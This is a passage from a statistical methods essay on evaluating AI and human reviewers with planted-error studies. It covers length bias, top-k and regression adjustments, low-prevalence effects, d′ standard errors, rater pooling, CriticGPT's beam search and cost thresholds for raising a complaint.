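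Longer critiques can also be more useful, but this depends on the critic. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), one model criticised web pages and another repaired them. For the critic trained with the paper's own method, the average score of the repaired pages rose from 38.5 with the shortest critiques to 54.0 with the longest. For critics trained in other ways, the link between length and score was weaker or irregular. Nobody set the lengths at random, so the critics may have written longer critiques for pages that were easier to repair.

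Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of OpenAIReview's advantage over a single prompt to volume, citing 19 comments per paper against 3.7. Those averages come from the conference papers, not the ones with planted errors, and the 3.7 comes from a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gap was still large when both setups used GPT-5.5, with OpenAIReview making about 22 comments per paper on the weaker conference papers and the single prompt making seven. Two other systems, Reviewer3 and 'coarse, scored below 30% in the error test, partly because their designers chose to return only the five to ten most important comments.

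### Budgets, top-k scores and curves

The simplest remedy is to fix or cap the number of complaints each reviewer makes. Requiring exactly ten makes the lists equally long, but it forces a reviewer who has found four flaws to invent six more. A maximum of ten avoids this, but the lists can still differ in length, as the excerpt counts in Xi and colleagues' benchmark show. The limit also has to exceed the number of planted errors. With five complaints per paper, nobody could have caught more than half of Litvak's planted errors.

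Researchers can instead let reviewers write as much as they like, ask them to rank their complaints, and score only the top k. Scoring the same critiques at several values of k gives a curve of flaws caught against complaints scored. In FLAWS, the order of the models depends on k.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 6 | Top 10 | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
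| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

Gemini ranks third when scored on its first excerpt but last when scored on its full list. DeepSeek rises from fourth to second. Xi and colleagues sensibly recommend Grok over DeepSeek for people who have time to check only a few excerpts.

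A top-k score limits how much the user has to read, but it mixes the ability to find errors with the ability to rank them. Xi and colleagues asked for the most significant errors first, so a model lost credit for a good decision if it ranked a real, more serious flaw in the original paper above the planted one. Ranking by confidence would measure something else, and a reviewer might then lead with complaints that are certain but trivial.

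The curve keeps more information than any single k. Its horizontal axis counts all complaints, so unlike a FROC curve, it doesn't require anyone to judge the unmatched ones, but it also can't show whether they are true. As with FROC curves, comparisons are fair only up to the end of the shorter list, and Gemini's list usually ended at the fourth excerpt.

### Matching and regression

Another approach is to compare only critiques of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments on Litvak's papers and Gemini 3 Flash made 200, but Claude caught 52 errors and Gemini 36. With equal q, the extra comments would have caught about four more errors, so length is unlikely to explain the gap of 16.

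Comparing only critiques of similar length requires no assumption about how the catch rate rises with length, but it discards every critique without a match. This may exclude much of the output of GPT-5.5 run without reasoning, which made 704 comments, far more than any other system. The matched critiques may also be unusual, such as a terse reviewer's longest and a wordy reviewer's shortest. Researchers should at least match critiques of the same text, since a badly flawed paper deserves more complaints than a good one.

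Regression uses all the data. The best-known version comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, who worked on a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The judge favoured long answers. Their method translates to critiques roughly as follows:

log-odds of a catch = reviewer's ability + effect of length + easiness of the error

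After fitting this model to the data, the researcher sets the length effect to zero and calculates how often each reviewer would catch an error if their list were of standard length. Dubois and colleagues let the effect of length level off when the differences in length are large, which makes sense for lists of complaints too.

The adjustment reduced the reward for wordiness. Before it, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be verbose. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with rankings from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

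However, adjusting for length by regression can overcorrect. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested the adjustment on several kinds of GPT-4 answers, including a set meant to be of higher quality. People preferred this set to the baseline 66.7% of the time, but the adjusted score was 49.4%, which suggests no advantage. When the baseline answers were of similar length, people still preferred the set 58.9% of the time. So length probably accounted for about half of the apparent advantage, and the adjustment removed the real half too.

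Adjusting for length with a regression is riskier for critiques, because a reviewer who misses errors will naturally write a shorter list. The regression can then attribute the misses to the list's length and raise the reviewer's score to make up for them. Dubois and colleagues worried that developers would exploit this by deliberately truncating a model's bad answers, so they limited the size of the length effect to make doing so less rewarding.

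Regression also needs lists that overlap in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, you can't tell from the data how good they would be at the same length. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers in such cases, which would work well for reviewers too. Asking each reviewer for five, ten and twenty complaints about the same texts, in separate runs, shows how its catches change with length without the need to estimate this by regression.

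### Padding and catch-all complaints

Extra words can raise a critique's score even when they add no criticism, so counting complaints doesn't control for length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews from a machine learning conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated summaries, copied in the paper's abstract and spelled out multiple-choice answers, but added no new content. They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale. The largest effect, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should.

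The effect of length matters most in studies that ask people how thorough a critique is. Checking critiques against a record of planted errors should reduce this effect, unless the matching rule is based only on location. In that case, a reviewer who copied an abstract containing a planted error into the critique could get credit just for quoting it.

Vague complaints raise q itself. "The conclusions go beyond the evidence" fits many planted errors, and a tight limit on the number of complaints encourages such remarks. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested for them in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* On papers from *Nature* journals, 30.9% of GPT-4's comments overlapped with those of an individual human reviewer, compared with 28.6% between two human reviewers after controlling for the number of comments. The researchers then shuffled GPT-4's feedback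 so that each paper got comments written about another paper from the same journal and category. The overlap fell to 0.4%, and for papers from a machine learning conference it fell from 39.2% to 3.9%, so little of the agreement came from remarks that would fit any paper.

The equivalent in a planted-error study is to compare each critique with the errors planted in other papers. Any matches must be accidental, and because each critique keeps its own length and style, their rate is that reviewer's chance-hit rate. Comparing reviews of a paper's clean version with the errors planted in its altered version is even better, because the subject is the same. This rate can serve as b in the formula for matcher error. If a reviewer is credited with 60% of the real errors and 10% of the absent ones, and the matcher recognises every true find, the corrected hit rate is about 56%. The correction removes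 accidental hits without penalising a reviewer for finding more, but it still counts real finds that a reviewer makes only by reporting every faint suspicion.

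## How many items, errors and raters a study needs

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In visual search research by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If rarity has the same effect on people reviewing texts and code, a study in which half the items are flawed will overstate how many errors they would catch in ordinary work, where serious errors may be much rarer.

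### Rare errors

Rarity mainly changes the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition with targets in about half the displays to one with targets in 1–30% of them, most often 2–5%. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smallest studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The cause is also disputed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention.

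Radiologists show a similar pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the hospital's 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was an experiment. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the error rates.

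| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the experiment, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

All six radiologists in the later session found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not especially hard to see. The criterion moved by 0.44, with a standard error of roughly 0.15. The drop in d′ was about as large, but its standard error was roughly 0.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The clinic and the experiment differed in ways other than prevalence, though Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more careful with patients they believed were real.

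It is less certain that reviewers of texts would shift in the same direction. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the shift can reverse, and they start putting borderline items into a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewers of a paper both search for problems and decide whether each one counts as an error, and they seldom learn what they missed. A reviewer who finds few real errors might overlook more of them or start treating trivial problems as errors. An AI reviewer that reads each paper in a fresh session can learn how common errors are only from its prompt.

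To reproduce a realistic error rate of, say, 1%, a study with 50 flawed items needs 4,950 clean ones. Researchers can use fewer items by estimating d′ from a balanced set, then slipping a few planted errors and known clean items into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, to see what criterion people use there.

Planting too many flaws would change the behaviour under study. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Mixing in 50 more displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the T in the original 250. When there were two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra displays. A journal that regularly planted false citations might therefore make its reviewers better at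 spotting them, and would then overestimate how well they spot other errors.

### Several errors in one text

Finding one error can make a person less likely to find another. Radiologists call this **satisfaction of search**, after the idea that a reader who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding an easy target makes people more likely to miss a harder one, using faint faces hidden in pictures of forests. Each picture had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each person saw only one version of each picture. Sixty members of the public found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the easy face was also there. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. When members of the public missed the hard face, they searched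 for 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one and 16.5 seconds if the hard face was alone. Those who stopped searching soonest after finding a face also tended to have the largest drop in finding the hard one.

Earlier evidence that people stop searching early was mixed. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, describe a study of chest X-rays in which a second abnormality made radiologists miss more, although they searched for just as long. The first find may instead lead people to look for more of the same, or it may use up attention and memory. In some radiology studies false alarms fell along with hits, which looks like a stricter criterion, while in others only hits fell.

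If reviewers miss errors because they stop early, asking for a complete list should help. If they miss errors because they look for more of the same kind, planting three statistical errors in a paper will make its one false citation harder to find. There is little evidence on AI reviewers. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the severity of the other errors in a paper made no measurable difference, but they had no single-error copies for comparison.

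For verdicts, planting several errors has the opposite effect. Untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found 24% of the nine major errors in a paper. If they had an independent 24% chance of noticing each error, they would notice at least one in 91% of such papers, but in only 24% of papers with a single error. A high rejection rate for papers with many errors is therefore poor evidence of how often reviewers would reject a paper with one.

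Planting one error per text avoids both problems but requires more texts. Researchers who want to measure the interference can copy the three-version design. They should count everyone who read the version with two errors, because counting only those who found the easy error first excludes cases in which the hard error happened to stand out. In Hollingworth and colleagues' first experiment, the restricted count gives a loss of 12 percentage points, about three of which come from the selection.

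### The standard error of d′

A measured d′ is an estimate, and it can be a rough one. If all the judgements are independent, its variance is approximately

Var(d′) = H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₀ φ(z(F))²]

where n₁ is the number of flawed items, n₀ is the number of clean items, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point. The formula starts from the variance of a proportion, which for the hit rate is H(1 − H)/n₁. A small change in H changes z(H) by 1/φ(z(H)) times as much, so the variance has to be multiplied by the square of that factor. The false-alarm rate works the same way, and the two variances add because they come from different items.

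Suppose a rater rejects 80% of 50 flawed items and 20% of 50 clean ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The height of the normal curve at 0.84 is 0.28, so each rate adds 0.16/(50 × 0.28²), or about 0.041, to the variance of d′. The variance is 0.082 and the standard error is its square root, 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.2.

The standard error of the difference between two independent conditions of this size is √(0.082 + 0.082), or 0.40. The measured values must differ by 1.96 times this, about 0.8, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true difference is 0.8, the study will detect it only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 1.1.

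| Items of each kind, per condition | Standard error of d′ | Smallest significant difference | True difference needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Rater A and rater B from the earlier sections have d′ values of 1.53 and 1.09. If those are their true values, each rater would have to judge about 330 flawed and 330 clean items for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many studies of AI reviewers are much smaller.

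An unequal split wastes items. With 10 flawed items and 90 clean ones, the standard error in the worked example rises from 0.29 to 0.48, and it would take about 280 items in the same proportions to return it to 0.29. Easy items also reduce precision, because z changes quickly when a rate is near 0 or 1. A rater with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.42 with 50 items of each kind.

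An extreme criterion has the same effect. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives the example of a rater who says "yes" to 10 of 14 signals and 4 of 14 noise trials, for a d′ of 1.13 and a standard error of 0.50. A rater who says "yes" to 13 signals and 9 noise trials has almost the same d′, but the formula gives a standard error of 0.61. With so few trials, the formula is unreliable. In 1996, Jeff Miller tabulated the distribution of d′ by computer and found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 trials per condition. He recommended direct computation for smaller samples.

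### When judgements are not independent

Ten raters who judge the same 50 flawed and 50 clean items make 1,000 judgements, but these contain less information than 1,000 judgements of different items because some errors are hard for everyone. If the first five raters miss an error, the sixth will probably miss it too, so the sixth judgement adds little.

A standard approximation for the effective number of independent judgements is the total number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of raters per item and ρ is the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same item. If ρ is 0.3, the 500 judgements of flawed items are equivalent to about 135 independent ones. The standard error in the worked example is then 0.17, compared with 0.09 if all 500 were independent. Adding raters without limit would reduce it only to 0.16, while doubling the number of items would reduce it to 0.12.

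Whether a reviewer finds one error can also be correlated with whether they find another in the same paper, for instance because the paper is long or the reviewer doesn't know the field. If that correlation is 0.1, Litvak's 100 errors, ten to a paper, provide about as much information as 53 independent errors.

Judgements by the same rater are correlated because the rater applies the same criterion and has the same blind spots on every item. A thousand judgements by three people can show very precisely how good those three are, but a sample of three raters provides little evidence about other reviewers. Likewise, running an AI model ten times improves the estimate for that model but adds no evidence about other models.

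A few unusual items can also create a false difference between conditions. Robson and colleagues simulated experiments in which 44 people judged 24 pairs of fingerprints before a training course that had no effect, and 24 different pairs after it. When three of the later pairs were so easy that everyone got them right, scores improved significantly in more than half of the simulated experiments. With four easy pairs, the test needed as many as 96 pairs before d′ stopped showing a false improvement most of the time. They recommend giving half the participants the two sets in the opposite order, or drawing each participant's items at random from a large pool.

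### Bootstrap, probit models and multi-reader methods

The item-level bootstrap is the simplest way to account for related judgements. A program draws texts at random from the study, with replacement, until it has as many as the study used, so some texts appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the copies, errors and judgements for each text it draws. The program then recalculates the score and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores form the 95% confidence interval.

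Zubeldia and colleagues did this with 2,000 repetitions for each group of 15 papers. Their intervals show that clustering sometimes matters little. On the machine learning papers, the hit rate of GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt had a margin of error of 5.3 points, while treating the 180 errors as independent would give 5.7. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt had a margin of 9.1 points, compared with 7.5 if the errors were treated as independent. The differences may be small partly because nearly every paper had the same mix of error types and severities. But 15 papers are too few for a very reliable bootstrap.

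A study can detect smaller differences between two reviewers when both review the same texts, because a hard text is hard for both. On astrophysics papers, the separate intervals for Skepthical and for GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt overlap. But when Zubeldia and colleagues resampled the papers and calculated the difference between the two reviewers each time, Skepthical's lead was significant.

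Resampling texts doesn't allow for differences between raters. A mixed-effects probit model can handle both. It predicts the chance that rater j rejects item i:

z(chance of rejection) = −(c + uⱼ) + (d′ + vⱼ)x + wᵢ

Here x is ½ for a flawed item and −½ for a clean one. Without uⱼ, vⱼ and wᵢ, the model gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, which are the usual definitions of d′ and c rearranged. The term uⱼ allows raters to have different criteria, vⱼ allows them to differ in sensitivity, and wᵢ allows some items to attract more rejections than others. To test an AI assistant, researchers add one term for whether the rater had its help and another for that term multiplied by x. The first measures the change in readiness to object, and the second the change in d′.

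This model's d′ isn't directly comparable with ordinary d′. It is larger because the model separates differences between items from the noise, whereas ordinary d′ counts them as noise. If wᵢ has a standard deviation of 1, a model d′ of 2.0 corresponds to an ordinary d′ of about 2.0/√2, or 1.4, for a single rater.

Radiologists have their own methods for comparing two ways of reading scans. In a **multi-reader multi-case** (MRMC) study, several readers usually read every case in both ways. The variance of the average improvement is roughly

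s_R²/R + s_C²/C + s_E²/(RC)

where R is the number of readers and C is the number of cases. The improvement varies between readers by s_R and between cases by s_C, and s_E covers everything else. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but leaves the first as it was. Suppose an AI assistant's benefit, measured in d′, has a standard deviation of 0.4 across reviewers. With five reviewers, the standard error can't fall below 0.18 however many texts they read, and the average benefit would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant. With 20 reviewers, about 0.2 could be enough.

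The 1992 Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method uses the jackknife to measure how much each case contributed to each reader's score, then analyses those contributions to separate the sources of variation. It works for any score that researchers can recalculate with a case left out, including the area under an ROC or AFROC curve. Researchers who care only about three particular AI systems can drop the reader term, but their conclusions then apply only to those three.

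Reviewers shouldn't read the same text twice in quick succession, because they may remember the error. Evans and colleagues left nine months between sessions. It is usually easier to have half the reviewers read each text with help and the other half without, swapping the groups from one text to the next.

### Why pooling raters biases d′

Researchers often calculate one d′ from all the raters' combined verdicts. If the raters have different criteria, the result is too low. For example, it would be below 2 for two raters who each have a d′ of 2 if one is strict (c = 1) and the other is lenient (c = −1).

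| | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Lenient rater | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.28 |

The pooled figures match those of a neutral rater with much less ability than either person. This happens because the ROC curve bends, so the point halfway between two points on it lies below the curve. If many raters' criteria follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, pooling divides d′ by about √(1 + s²), a loss of 11% when s = 0.5. The pooled d′ of 1.13 for the experts in the EduPanel study is therefore probably lower than a typical expert's own d′.

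The bias can also create a false improvement. If training led both raters in the table to adopt a neutral criterion, their pooled d′ would rise from 1.28 to 2.00, even though neither had become better at telling flawed items from clean ones. An AI assistant that gave everyone the same idea of what counts as an error could have the same effect.

Calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging avoids this bias, as long as each rater judges enough items. With only ten items each, the average depends heavily on the correction for extreme rates. The probit model is then a better choice because it estimates all the raters together.

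### What to report

Caruso and colleagues found roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest lacked the necessary data. They also had to treat the two conditions as separate groups when the same people had taken part in both but the paper didn't give the correlation between their scores, which underestimates the effect.

Printing the counts prevents much of this. Robson and colleagues printed theirs for 44 fingerprint experts and 44 novices. The experts said "same finger" for 396 of 515 matching pairs and 64 of 541 non-matching pairs, and the novices said it for 362 and 282. Readers can use these counts to calculate a pooled d′ of about 1.92 for the experts and 0.48 for the novices, even though their hit rates were only seven percentage points apart. The individual data are online, so readers can also analyze each participant separately.

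A planted-error study should report:

- **Counts:** hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for each rater in each condition, or the number of responses at each confidence level.
- **Individual judgements:** a file with one row per judgement that identifies the rater, item, source text, condition and verdict. If privacy rules this out, the mean and variance of the hit and false-alarm rates across raters are the next best thing, because Botella and Suero (2019) provide a way to estimate the variance of d′ from them.
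- **Design:** the number of flawed and clean items, the number of errors in each flawed item, and what raters knew about how common errors were.
- **Complaints:** for open-ended critiques, every complaint with its confidence rating, the planted error it matched (if any), and whether an adjudicator called it correct, trivial or spurious.
- **AI reviewers:** the model version, the full prompt and the results of each run.
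- **Calculations:** the formula for each index, any correction for extreme rates, whether the researchers pooled or averaged across raters, and whether the confidence intervals allow for differences between items, raters or both.

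## Trading thoroughness against spurious complaints

A reviewer who reports weaker suspicions will usually find more errors but also make more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that they trained to criticise code. ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming harder to spot, and OpenAI wanted the critiques to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF.

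### How people and models compared

The study took its code from ChatGPT's answers in OpenAI's training data and used two kinds of bug, inserted and detected. Paid contractors created the inserted bugs by editing the code to add a subtle mistake, then described it as if they had found it in a code review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this strictly. The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had noticed and described.

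The detected bugs are more natural but easier to find, since someone had already found them. The inserted bugs are harder and more severe but differ from the mistakes ChatGPT usually makes. Both test sets contain only code with a known bug, so the results don't show how often CriticGPT complains about sound code.

Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on four attributes:

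- whether it covered every clear and severe problem (comprehensiveness)
- whether it included the known bug
- whether it contained any invented problem or any nitpick
- how helpful it was overall, taking style into account

Long critiques tend to do well on the first two attributes and badly on the third. The questions about invented problems and nitpicks covered only whether a critique had any, so one with a single invented problem could get the same rating as one with five.

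Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. Even so, both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and less because they were unfamiliar with some programming libraries or because the bugs were difficult.

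This makes the models' higher catch rate hard to interpret, because critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug, and models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

Overall, raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors', more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs but only 63% of the time on detected ones. The detected bugs are the fairer test, because most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs and it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them.

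### What people added

In another condition, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones. These teams wrote much more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems and made the fewest nitpicks, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and then ChatGPT.

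OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures how often raters preferred a critique, not how many bugs it caught. On detected bugs, raters preferred the human-CriticGPT team's critique to an unaided contractor's 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critique to the contractor's 62.8% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of a little over two points, so the overall ratings don't show whether adding a person helped or hurt. The teams' advantage over CriticGPT was that they made fewer spurious or trivial complaints.

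McAleese and colleagues also tested judgement more directly. They showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. A general readiness to object can't help with this choice. Providing AI critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to how often contractors chose correctly. The test was hard for the critic, an early version, because the researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failing ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a higher catch rate leads to better judgements.

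### Force Sampling Beam Search

Training had made CriticGPT cautious. On detected bugs, it made fewer spurious complaints than ChatGPT but could also be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), that could produce longer critiques without retraining the model. CriticGPT's critiques consist of highlights, which are passages quoted from the code, each followed by a comment. The search uses a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate a critique. It works as follows:

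1. The program forces CriticGPT to begin a highlight, so that it has to find something to comment on, and samples four critiques.
2. It keeps the best two.
3. It forces each of these to continue with another highlight and samples four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of sampling, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
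5. It picks the critique with the highest score.

The score is

score = reward + w × number of highlights

where w is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose the search produces these three critiques, among others.

| Highlights | Reward | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **2.0** | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | **3.4** |

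The shortest critique wins when the weight on length, w, is zero, and the longest wins when w is 0.5, even though the reward model predicts that people will like the longest one least. The weight is the largest drop in reward allowed for one more highlight, so raising it has much the same effect as making a rater's criterion more lenient.

McAleese and colleagues tried four weights, which produced critiques at the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length. The standard version of CriticGPT used the weight for the 50th percentile and averaged four highlights. They plotted the comprehensiveness of each version's critiques against how well they avoided invented problems and nitpicks. The points form a curve on which more comprehensive critiques contain more spurious or trivial complaints.

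The curve resembles an ROC curve, but its axes show how often raters scored a critique better than competing critiques on each attribute. You can't calculate d′ from them because that requires hit and false-alarm rates.

The teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than any point on this curve, with fewer spurious or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone at the same comprehensiveness. This is stronger evidence of improvement than a higher catch rate, because changing the weight could also raise the catch rate, but only by moving CriticGPT along its own curve. The improvement probably came from contractors deleting bad comments. But the comparison covers only detected bugs. It also counts invented problems and nitpicks together, so the contractors may have removed more trivial comments than false ones.

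McAleese and colleagues don't say which point on the curve is best for training ChatGPT. A longer critique helps raters notice bugs, but they acknowledge that raters sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about an invented problem. The ideal experiment would collect a separate set of ratings with each version of the critic, train a model on each set and compare the results, but they considered this too expensive.

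### When a complaint is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues explain that they chose precision over recall for the code reviewer OpenAI had in everyday use by December 2025. They accepted that it would miss somewhat more bugs, because programmers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms.

Users can instruct the reviewer to report only the most critical problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between. Like the weight in FSBS, these instructions trade problems caught against false alarms. But GPT-5 both caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change.

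The results from daily use are harder to interpret. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of those comments, 46% lead to a further change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The reviewer may be less accurate on AI-written code, or people may be less willing to revise it.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a rule for deciding whether a complaint is worth making. The expected benefit should exceed the expected cost:

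P(correct) × savings > checking cost + P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost

Call the chance that the complaint is correct p, the savings from a correct complaint S, the cost of checking V, and the extra harm from a false alarm A. The reader has to check every complaint, right or wrong, so V doesn't depend on p. The rule becomes

pS > V + (1 − p)A

Adding pA to both sides gives p(S + A) > V + A, so the complaint is worth making if

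p > (V + A) / (S + A)

If S = 10, V = 1 and A = 2, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25. A complaint with that chance of being right has an expected saving of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and an expected cost of 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The threshold changes a lot with the costs, as these invented cases show.

| Complaint | S | V | A | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Serious security flaw | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
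| Ordinary bug that is hard to check | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary bug, but false alarms destroy trust | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Typo in a private notebook | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the typo isn't worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain of it. In general, a complaint that saves less effort than it takes to check is never worth making. Nitpicks, in this calculation, are complaints with a high p and a low S.

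The threshold applies to the least certain complaint the reviewer should make, so overall precision will be higher than the threshold. If the complaints' chances of being right were spread evenly between 25% and 100%, about 63% of the complaints would be correct.

The formula doesn't favour precision by itself. With S = 10 and V = 1, a reviewer should demand at least an 80% chance of being right only if A is 35 or more, which means one false alarm does three and a half times as much harm as a correct complaint does good. That seems too high for the time one false alarm wastes, but it could be reasonable if programmers learn from false alarms to ignore later warnings. Trębacz and colleagues don't publish values for these quantities, and they call their own balance an "opinionated guess".

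Applying the rule also requires a realistic estimate of p for each complaint, which a language model's own confidence ratings may not provide.

### The optimal criterion

Signal detection theory gives the same rule. A correct complaint gains S − V and a wrong one loses V + A, so a rater should object if the odds that the item is flawed are above (V + A)/(S − V). In the example, the threshold is 3 to 9, or a probability of 0.25.

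The odds depend on how common flaws are as well as on how suspicious the item looks. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often flawed items produce that amount of evidence than clean items do. If a share π of the items is flawed, the odds beforehand are π/(1 − π). The rater should therefore object when the likelihood ratio exceeds

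β = [(1 − π)/π] × [(V + A)/(S − V)]

In the equal-variance model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a criterion c is d′ × c. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln(β) / d′

The table applies this to rater A (d′ = 1.53), with the same costs as before. One verdict on an item counts as one complaint.

| Share of items flawed | β | Best c | H | F | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
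| 50% | 0.33 | −0.72 | 93% | 48% | 66% |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.72 | 52% | 7% | 46% |
| 2% | 16.3 | 1.83 | 14% | 0.5% | 38% |

The rater's ability and the penalties for errors are the same in every row, but the best hit rate ranges from 93% to 14%. When few items are flawed, most suspicious-looking items are clean, so the rater needs much stronger evidence before objecting. Some of people's reluctance to report rare targets may therefore be sensible, although it's still harmful if a miss is very serious.

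This matters when researchers tune a reviewer on planted errors. Suppose they choose the best criterion for a study in which half the items are flawed, then use the reviewer on 1,000 items of which only 20 are flawed. The reviewer would catch about 19 of the flawed items but reject about 472 clean ones, for a net loss of roughly 1,250 in the example's units. With the best criterion for these 1,000 items, it would catch only three flawed items and reject five clean ones, for a net gain of about 12. A reviewer with this d′ is barely worth using when flaws are so rare and a correct complaint saves so little.

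The best operating point on an ROC curve is where the slope equals β. β depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and on how common flaws are, so the curve alone isn't enough to find that point. The curve from FSBS has the same limitation.

### Bug reports to open-source projects

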